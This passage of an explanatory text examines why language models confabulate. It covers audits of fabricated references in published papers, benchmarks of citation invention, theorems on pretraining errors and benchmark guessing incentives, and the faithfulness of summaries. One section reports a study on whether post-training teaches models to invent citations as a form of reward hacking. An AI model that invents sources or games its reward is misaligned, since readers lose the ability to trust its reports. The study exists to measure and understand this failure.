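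Some invented references have since reached the scientific literature. For *Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They checked some 97 million references that carried an identifier, a code that leads to one particular paper, and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). A typical fake pairs a plausible title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fakes.

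Topaz's group then did the same for other sciences and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October (press release in Business News This Week, 2026). The group used an automated tool to check the 21.6 million references that had an identifier in 500,000 papers from physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computing. The tool flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts checked a random 400 of these references and confirmed 85.8%, so roughly one in seven may be a false alarm. Physics had the highest rate (25.6 affected papers in 10,000) and chemistry the lowest (4.3). Journals had retracted two of the 619 papers by the time of the audit.

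| Share of papers with an invented reference | 2023 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (*Lancet* audit) | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Physical sciences, engineering and computing (PNAS audit) | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 435 |

The biomedical figures come from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). "Early 2026" means the first seven weeks of the year in the biomedical row and the first three months in the other row.

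Neither audit establishes that AI caused the made-up references. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz's group said that its *Lancet* analysis couldn't determine the cause, and that possibilities include paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers), deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI. The PNAS audit has the same limit, because both audits look for titles that don't exist, and finding one doesn't show who or what made it up. The timing suggests language models, but paper mills could have grown over the same years, and they could also be using language models.

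Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, come closer to identifying the cause. They searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references, drawn from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Some titles always fail to match because of misprints or obscure sources, and the rate of these failures was fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science preprints), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 1.91% on SSRN (social science papers) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles).

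The paper estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December. Across subfields on arXiv, the use of language models, estimated from signs of AI in the writing, correlates with the rate of invented references at 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This doesn't prove that AI caused the excess, but together with the baseline it makes AI the most likely main cause.

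Zhao and colleagues find about 270 invented references per 100,000 in PubMed Central, while the *Lancet* audit's figures imply about 4 in the same library. The dates explain some of this gap, since the *Lancet* figure averages over several years, but even in early 2026 its rate of affected papers was only about ten times the 2023 rate. Most of the gap probably comes from the method. The *Lancet* audit skipped references without an identifier and never estimated how many fakes it missed, so its count is closer to a minimum. The larger estimate would be too high if something besides invented references had also made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more frequent citation of obscure sources.

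Zhao and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they checked only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives an example of a faulty reference that a title search would have passed. It had the title of a real paper and the right conference, but every author was wrong and the page number was impossible.

Journals don't catch many invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most affected papers contain only a few, scattered among real ones, which suggests that their authors accepted a model's suggestions without looking them all up. Some papers contain many more. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a paper from a Korean research institute in which AI had made up eleven references. The researchers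 withdrew the paper, which was about an AI agent that acts as a biotechnology specialist, themselves.

### Do the newest models still invent references?

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about how often language models invent references. In September, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that models invented 55.4% of the references they were asked for. In November, *Nature* covered an analysis in which the newest models almost never invented references.

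Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and told 26 models to supply the full reference, including authors, journal, year and identifier. A program then searched four indexes for each title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and another 12.0% named a real paper without one. The models declined to answer in 1.7% of cases. Of all responses, 14.9% were correct in every detail.

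Individual models differed widely from the average. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier 77.6% of the time and got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fake. Declining is the right response when a model can't find a source, but the 10.2% figure alone would make the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

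When the models found a real paper, they often gave the correct first author and then made up the others. GPT-3 had similarly named Warren Harding's great-grandparents, in repeated runs, as Amos and Abigail Harding, Amos and Arvilla Harding, or Amos Nevins and Asenath Hoyt. Harding did have an ancestor called Amos, one generation further back. In both cases the model had apparently retained the beginning of the answer and completed it with names that sounded right. The invented papers also seem to be new each time. Fifty of the 69 removed references had been fakes, and the models hardly ever reproduced them.

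Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) published the analysis that *Nature* covered, *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect was left by the end of September 2026, and they called the finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

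By that measure, 22 of the 50 effects had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. The expired effects include miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long document, and dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Errors about specialised subjects had only weakened, which matters for science because most scientific questions are specialised. One of the three that became stronger is the tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers.

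Invented references are among the expired findings. Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's old prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. A finding can be labeled expired while some of the effect remains. If they measured the effect as a plain percentage, a fifth of the original 55% would be 11%. The label also describes the trend across all the models, so an individual model can do worse. The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

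The two studies differ partly because of the age of the models they cover. Topaz and colleagues included models from as early as March 2023, and their newest came out in May 2026, before either of the two that Queen and Zou single out. For the five models released in 2026, the rate of invention drops from 55.4% to 35.3%, which is a large improvement but still far from "almost never".

The tasks differ too, and this may matter as much. A model writing a literature review can keep to famous works, but one filling a gap after a particular sentence needs a source for that sentence, even if the source is obscure. Famous papers appear in the training text many times and obscure ones only once or twice. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites research in which a model's accuracy rose with the number of times other papers had cited the work. Linardon, Jarman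 and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found a similar pattern across subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented 6% of its references on major depression but 29% on the much less studied body dysmorphic disorder. The gap-filling task was also unusually hard because the 50 passages with a fake reference had no original paper to find, although a model could still have named a real one on the subject.

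The two studies may also differ in access to search. Topaz and colleagues tested every model without it, so the references came from the parameters alone. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test with 950 starting questions in law, medicine, research and programming. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's share of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. If the models in Queen and Zou's retest could search, the result shows that models now look papers up, but little about what they remember. The improvement is more impressive if they had no search. The published comparison of the two studies doesn't establish how much each factor contributes. One experiment could do so by testing the same models on both tasks with search on and off.

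For now, the safest conclusion is that the best current models seldom invent references in a general literature review, while older and smaller ones still do. Even good models of early 2026 invented references when they had to supply a specific source from memory. The number of fake references in print can still keep rising. In response to the new analysis, Topaz pointed out that more researchers now use language models and that many don't use the newest. Papers also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025.

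### Why a real reference doesn't make an explanation true

Suppose the biochemist asks a current model about her cloudy tube, and it gives the same answer as before, but cites a paper on how temperature affects protein solubility. She searches a database for the title and confirms within a minute that the paper exists. To learn whether cold made her own sample cloudy, she still has to warm the tube and check a drop under the microscope for bacteria, because nobody has done that experiment on her sample yet.

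Zhao and colleagues describe checking references as one of the easiest problems of this kind. References are separate items in a standard form, and large indexes of them already exist. This also lets developers improve a model's references without improving its explanations. They can connect the model to a search engine, or have a program look up every title during training and reward the model for real ones. A program can't look up most causal claims. Even checking that a paper supports a sentence is harder than checking that the paper exists. In HalluHard, 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's research answers with search contained content that the cited source didn't support.

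A false explanation can also have accurate references. Someone who holds the distance theory of the seasons could cite real papers on the shape of Earth's orbit, with every author, year and page number correct. Those references would still help readers trace the evidence, since anyone who opened the papers could find the date of Earth's closest approach to the Sun, which refutes the theory.

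## Why does learning to predict text not produce truth?

The pretraining loss described earlier for GPT-3 doesn't depend on whether a text is true. Over a whole corpus, training reduces the average of this loss:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a piece of text, p is the distribution the training text comes from, and p̂ is the distribution the model has learned. E is the average over texts drawn from p. This average is smallest when p̂ equals p, so a perfect model would write each text exactly as often as people do.

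Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the texts that explain summer attribute it to Earth's distance from the sun and 40% to the tilt of Earth's axis. A model that assigns the two explanations those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the tilt 90% has a loss of 1.42, although it would be right far more often. If it gave the tilt 100%, its loss would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to an explanation that appears in the texts.

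The model can adjust the 60:40 split to the kind of text it is predicting. Texts from astronomy courses name the tilt much more often than forum posts do, so the model can lower its loss by learning which explanation each kind of source tends to give. Predicting what sources say usually gives the right answer to trivia questions, because most texts that mention the capital of France, for example, get it right. But a popular false explanation can appear more often than the true one, and for an open scientific problem, the corpus may not contain a true explanation at all.

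### Asking for the truth

Some philosophers writing about GPT-3 argued that asking a model for the truth can't work reliably, even if the model has learned who writes what, because telling the truth isn't among the tasks it can perform. On their account, a model can perform a task if correct answers follow a regular pattern in text and a prompt can specify the task. Translation meets both conditions. They thought truth-telling fails the second because the word "truthfully" appears in court reports and also in detective novels, where the truth is whatever happened in the story. For a program that has only text, an instruction to answer truthfully amounts to an instruction to be consistent with the rest of the text.

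They thought the first condition fails too. No rule connects one person's birthplace with another's, so the model has to memorise each one. It doesn't have room to store them all exactly, so it stores only roughly what fits in that place in the text. The British politician John Prescott was born in Prestatyn, but GPT-3 wrote that he was born in Hull, where he had studied and which he later represented in Parliament.

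The argument is right that the training objective doesn't single out the actual world, but it probably overstates the problem. Text contains clues about which world it describes, because novels and encyclopedias differ in style, and independent accounts of the real world agree with one another more than novels do. GPT-3 did best on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, when the prompt encouraged careful answers.

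The point about memory may even favour true explanations. Earth's tilt accounts for the seasons, the long summer days, the midnight sun and the January heat in Sydney. A model that represented the tilt could predict many kinds of text using little memory, whereas knowing Prescott's birthplace helps predict almost nothing else. But a model can also lower its loss by learning the phrases people use to discuss the seasons, and the loss alone doesn't show which it has learned.

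### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is true. They presented the argument again in *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one, and computer scientists already know a lot about when recognition fails.

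The analysis covers only plausible strings of text, which are divided into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it writes something from E. The training text contains nothing from E.

Next they set up a classification problem called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its examples come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It counts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of examples that it misclassifies is err_iiv. Then:

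err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a simple kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes strings it gives a probability above the threshold and how often those strings occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If the model wrote such strings too often, scaling all their probabilities down together would reduce the loss, and training should already have done that.

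The bound comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. One is to accept an error as valid. This happens when the model gives the error a probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least that much to err.

It may also reject valid strings. If the rejected ones make up 30% of the training distribution, the model must write below-threshold strings 30% of the time, give or take δ. Valid strings can't account for much of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of example makes up only half of the classification problem.

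The smallest example is a single person whose birthday the model never saw. There are 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong, and the model spreads its probability evenly over them. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies only the correct date, which gives an err_iiv of one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

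### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a prediction about a real corpus, we need to know how many facts the model will have no basis for. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already shown how to estimate this for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from patterns in the data. One of their examples is that someone had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They used a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, in which the chance that the next fact will be new is roughly the share of facts in the sample that have appeared exactly once.

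Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training corpus are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If someone removes a birthday statement at random, 20% of the time the rest of the corpus won't contain that person's birthday. A new birthday statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of the time it will concern a person whose birthday wasn't in the training corpus. The model will get nearly all of those birthdays wrong.

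Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays |E_c| is 364. With 100 million examples and an sr of 20%, the second term takes off 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, so the model gets at least 18% wrong, less whatever δ comes to. With only a million examples the third term is about 12 points and the bound says much less. For large collections it can't be improved much, because Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated model can get its error rate down to about sr.

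The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining discourages that. Obituaries, for example, give a date of birth without discussing whether the writer knew it. A calibrated model expresses ignorance about as often as its training text does.

The theorem does not cover most invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears several times online, on its authors' CVs and in publication indexes. They conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause.

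Neither theorem makes confabulation inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly. If 1% of the training texts say "I don't know" and a model always does, its δ is 0.99 and the bound allows an error rate of zero. The theorems establish a trade-off between avoiding errors and matching the training text, and post-training can change a model's balance between the two. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

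### Why explanations are different from birthdays

Someone who had never read an explanation of the seasons could work it out from geometry and a few observations. Because the explanation isn't an arbitrary fact, the number of facts seen only once in training doesn't predict how often a model will get it wrong. A second cause of error, which Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, better explains such mistakes. The model may be of a type that can't represent the pattern, or it may be able to but fit the pattern badly.

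A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the two words before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". But the last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model has to use the same probabilities for both. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets the next word wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

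Letter counting is a more recent case. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the improvement came from using the same information better.

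False explanations can arise in the same way. If a model has learned that "protein", "cold" and "cloudy" go together but has no usable representation of how solubility depends on temperature and concentration, it will explain a familiar case correctly and an unusual one wrongly. A model can also copy a false explanation from its training text, such as the theory that Earth's changing distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as a separate factor.

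The biochemist's question about her cloudy tube involves both kinds of fact. A better model could get the general chemistry right, but whether protein came out of solution in her tube last night is an arbitrary fact, like a person's birthday.

The theory is also much less exact for explanations than for birthdays, where anyone with the corpus can count the facts that appear only once. When errors come from a poor model, the bound depends on the lowest misclassification rate that models of that type can reach, which Kalai and colleagues don't estimate for any scientific subject. They also count an answer as an error if it contains a single falsehood, so an explanation with the wrong cause and one with a misspelled name would count equally as errors.

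### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an abstention may get a lower grade than a passable answer that contains made-up material.

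They propose telling the model in the question itself how confident it should be before answering. With a threshold of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure should then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. Under ordinary marking it should expect 0.6 points and would do better to guess.

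| Marking rule | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right-or-wrong | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

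The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that benchmarks are the main reason models still guess. The 2025 paper supports that claim with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, not by training the same model under both rules. Developers can also evidently train models to abstain despite the benchmarks, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests in the reference test by Topaz's group.

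The proposal is also harder to apply to explanations, because the marker has to know which answers are right. That is easy for a birthday and possible for the cause of the seasons, but there is no answer key for a question that scientists haven't settled.

### Does post-training teach models to invent citations?

Post-training may even encourage confabulation. People and automated graders tend to like answers that cite sources, and checking the sources takes time, so a model could earn a high reward by citing fake ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

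In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea with predictions he registered before collecting data. He wrote 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third were about things that don't exist, so any citation would be fake.

Twelve open models from three families answered every question. Each family included a pretrained model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. The models answered under four prompts: the plain question, a request for at least two citations, a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, and a request for an equally long answer that didn't mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search rechecked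 doubtful ones.

The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. Asking for citations raised the estimated share of post-trained models' answers with at least one fake citation from 34.2% to 73.7%, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the pretrained models. Asking for a long answer had a much smaller effect on the post-trained models, so length explains only part of the rise.

The low figures for pretrained models overstate their reliability, because an answer without citations counts as free of fakes. The pretrained version of OLMo-2 cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, against 76.3% for the post-trained version. Naboulsi later added three models, including one more pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt asked for citations, its share of answers with fakes rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in the post-trained models, for reasons he doesn't know.

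On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with a fake rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest there, because a real source exists, the model probably can't recall it, and a fake looks just as good to a grader who doesn't check. The prediction failed. The rise in odds per stage was 1.09 times that for well-known works, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21, so there may be no difference. With fifteen models the figure was 0.93.

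Most of the increase had also happened by the first stage of post-training, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which use preferences and rewards, added comparatively little. This fits the idea that models learn to supply citations because the examples contain them at least as well as it fits reward hacking.

To test what a careless grader might reward, Naboulsi also trained a simple program to tell post-trained answers from pretrained ones by the surface features of their citations. It picked the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a family that it hadn't seen, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. Such a grader would reward the number of citations, and the results don't show that it would reward fake citations for looking convincing.

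Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". The study never changed the reward during training, so it can't show that the reward caused the fakes. It also tested no closed commercial models, and its largest models have about 70 billion parameters. The program that judged citations became stricter partway through the run and tended to call real citations fake, and one person did all the hand-checking. These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but the effect of asking for citations is large enough to remain despite them. The rise in post-trained models was 39.5 points, and it was still 25.5 points without one late correction to the data.

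### Errors that lead to more errors

A model writes each claim with all its earlier ones in the input, so an early mistake can affect the rest of a long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites research in which models gave a wrong answer and then defended it, even though they could recognise it as false when they saw it separately.

Chakrabarti had models from three open families write long factual answers, then used a Claude model with web search to check each claim. If one claim was unsupported, the next was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.71 times as likely in the version with 8 billion. He reads this as errors snowballing faster in bigger models.

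The larger model did better after both supported and unsupported claims, which the ratio alone does not show. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. After an unsupported claim, it fell less, from about 80% to about 50% (the first two figures multiplied by the ratios).

The same applies to whole answers. On one set of general questions, the share of unsupported claims in the smallest model's answers rose from about 63% at the start to roughly 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the share rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The paper's title is true of how quickly answers deteriorate, but a reader would still be better off with the larger model throughout.

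Errors might also cluster because some subjects are harder. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a single answer can still have easy and hard parts.

He also ran a stronger model alongside the one being tested. Where the two diverged sharply, his program lowered the probability of words on which their disagreement was unusually large, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Applying the change only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

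This is better evidence that one error helps cause the next, but some of the benefit may come from information that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, since a user who had the stronger model could ask it directly.

Explanations seem especially prone to this problem because their later steps depend on the earlier ones. If the biochemist's model first names bacteria as the cause, it will probably go on to discuss contaminated buffer and sterile filters. Chakrabarti asked for factual accounts of people and other subjects and left out step-by-step reasoning, so his figures don't measure the size of the effect in scientific explanations.

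## How does confabulation differ from summarisation?

A reader can check each sentence of a model's summary against the original paper. When the biochemist asks why her sample turned cloudy, there may be no document that contains the answer, so she has to check the explanation against the sample itself. A summary should therefore be faithful, meaning that it agrees with its source, while an explanation should be factual, meaning that it agrees with the world regardless of what anyone has written.

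A language model produces both confabulations and summaries by predicting tokens. When it summarises, the source is part of its input and self-attention can draw on it, so words that match the source usually become much more probable. The model can still produce other words, some of which would be mistakes.

### Faithful, true, both or neither

The table shows four sentences a model might write when summarising this invented abstract: "In 40 mice, drug X reduced tumour volume by 18%; the mechanism was not studied." The last column covers the case where somebody had swapped the cage labels, so the mice with the smaller tumours were really the untreated ones.

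| Sentence in the summary | Agrees with the abstract? | True if the study was right? | True if the labels were swapped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug X reduced tumour volume by 18% in mice." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Drug X increased tumour volume in mice." | No, it reverses the result | No | Yes |
| "Drug X shrinks tumours in patients." | No, it adds a claim | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Drug X reduced tumour volume by cutting off the tumours' blood supply." | No, it adds a claim | Unknown | No |

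With the labels swapped, the drug made the tumours about 22% larger (100/82 = 1.22). The summary that is faithful to the abstract is then false, and the reversed summary is true. A reader who checked both against the abstract would approve the false one, because finding the mistake would require checking the mice themselves.

Some cancer drugs restrict a tumour's blood supply, so if the study was right, the added mechanism might be right too. The sentence would still be unfaithful, because the researchers hadn't studied the mechanism. Changing it to "The researchers found that drug X cuts off the blood supply" would make it worse, because that directly contradicts the abstract and would be false even if the drug did work that way.

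A sentence can be unfaithful to its source without being a confabulation. If a summary added that mice are mammals, it would go beyond the abstract, but plenty of training text supports the claim. The reversed result is a confabulation even if it happens to be true, while the false summary of the mislabelled study isn't, because the abstract supports it.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

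In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) named two ways a summary can be unfaithful. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents the source, as the reversed result does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that a reader couldn't infer from the source, such as the blood supply.

Trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems, all older than GPT-3. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of the summaries misrepresented the article or added to it. So did 77% of the opening sentences that journalists had written for the same articles, but the journalists mostly added background they knew. Only 7% of their sentences misrepresented the article, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries.

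The systems had learned to summarise from more than 200,000 such opening sentences. This probably taught them to add details as journalists do, but they lacked the journalists' information. In a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative candidate for mayor of London, one system called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. That figure may be a little high, because they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed it was.

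Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. One model correctly added that Goldsmith's election was in 2016, which wasn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also suggests that they could help. That seems reasonable for news, but it is riskier in a summary of a scientific paper, because readers want to know what the study showed. If the summary adds a mechanism, even a correct one, they will assume that the researchers tested it.

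A summary can also be faithful but useless, such as "The paper reports a study of drug X." *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model refuses every question and scores 100% for faithfulness. ChatGPT-5-mini came close to this in some conditions. When the prompt warned it not to make things up, its faithfulness score rose in exactly the tests where it failed to find the facts. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a measure of how much of the source the model reported.

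Current models summarise single documents much better than the systems of 2020 did. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about weather-modelling papers with 86% to 98% accuracy. Since 2023, the software company Vectara has publicly ranked models by how faithful their summaries are (*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, 2025). A copy of the May 2026 scores on the website CodingFleet (2026) lists error rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are only a rough guide because they are second-hand and rely on Vectara's own program to detect errors. The articles summarised also weren't chosen to represent scientific papers.

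### Summaries that claim more than the paper

In science, the commonest problem may be a summary that keeps the result but drops its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A result about particular people or animals becomes a claim about a whole category, as when "in 40 mice" disappears from the mouse abstract.
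- The past tense becomes the present, so "reduced" turns into "reduces".
- A finding becomes advice, such as "Doctors should consider drug X."

According to one of the original abstracts, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A doctor needs those details to work out what would happen if she prescribed the drug, and Woodward thinks an explanation should answer that kind of question.

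The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contain at least one broad conclusion. For the right-hand column, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
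| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they haven't tested that explanation. Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

They describe Llama's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but that number is a ratio of odds, adjusted for other factors. The raw counts, 89 and 20, differ by a factor of about four and a half. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were also 4.85 times those of medical experts who summarise new studies for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. That is a large difference, but it doesn't mean that nearly five times as many of the models' summaries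 had broad conclusions. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

The Claude models' summaries also didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference fell just short of significance. It wrote 40 broad summaries, compared with the 20 broad abstracts, so the result is weak evidence that the model avoids claiming more than a paper does.

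A larger doubt is whether a change from past to present tense should count as overgeneralisation. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Many scientists would consider that change harmless. In the published breakdown for the older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The headline rates may therefore include many harmless changes along with serious ones like the dulaglutide summary. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified, so they measured the summaries' faithfulness rather than their truth.

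They tested their newest models in March 2025. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that language models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople or experts did. If models treat such statements as more credible, that could explain why they write them so often. But the follow-up didn't measure how often these newer models overgeneralise when they summarise a paper.

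### Does retrieval turn an explanation into a summary?

If summaries are easier to get right and to check, it makes sense to give a model documents before it explains anything. This is called retrieval. A program turns the user's question into a vector and does the same for every passage in a large collection. It then ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the question's, typically by multiplying the two vectors together number by number and adding up the results. The best few passages go into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, as usual. The probability of each token is now

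p(x_t | q, d_1, …, d_K, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where q is the question, d_1 to d_K are the retrieved passages, and x_1 to x_{t−1} are the tokens the model has already written.

This formula does not require the answer to depend on the passages. A model can assign almost the same probabilities whatever the passages contain, and then it is still answering from its parameters.

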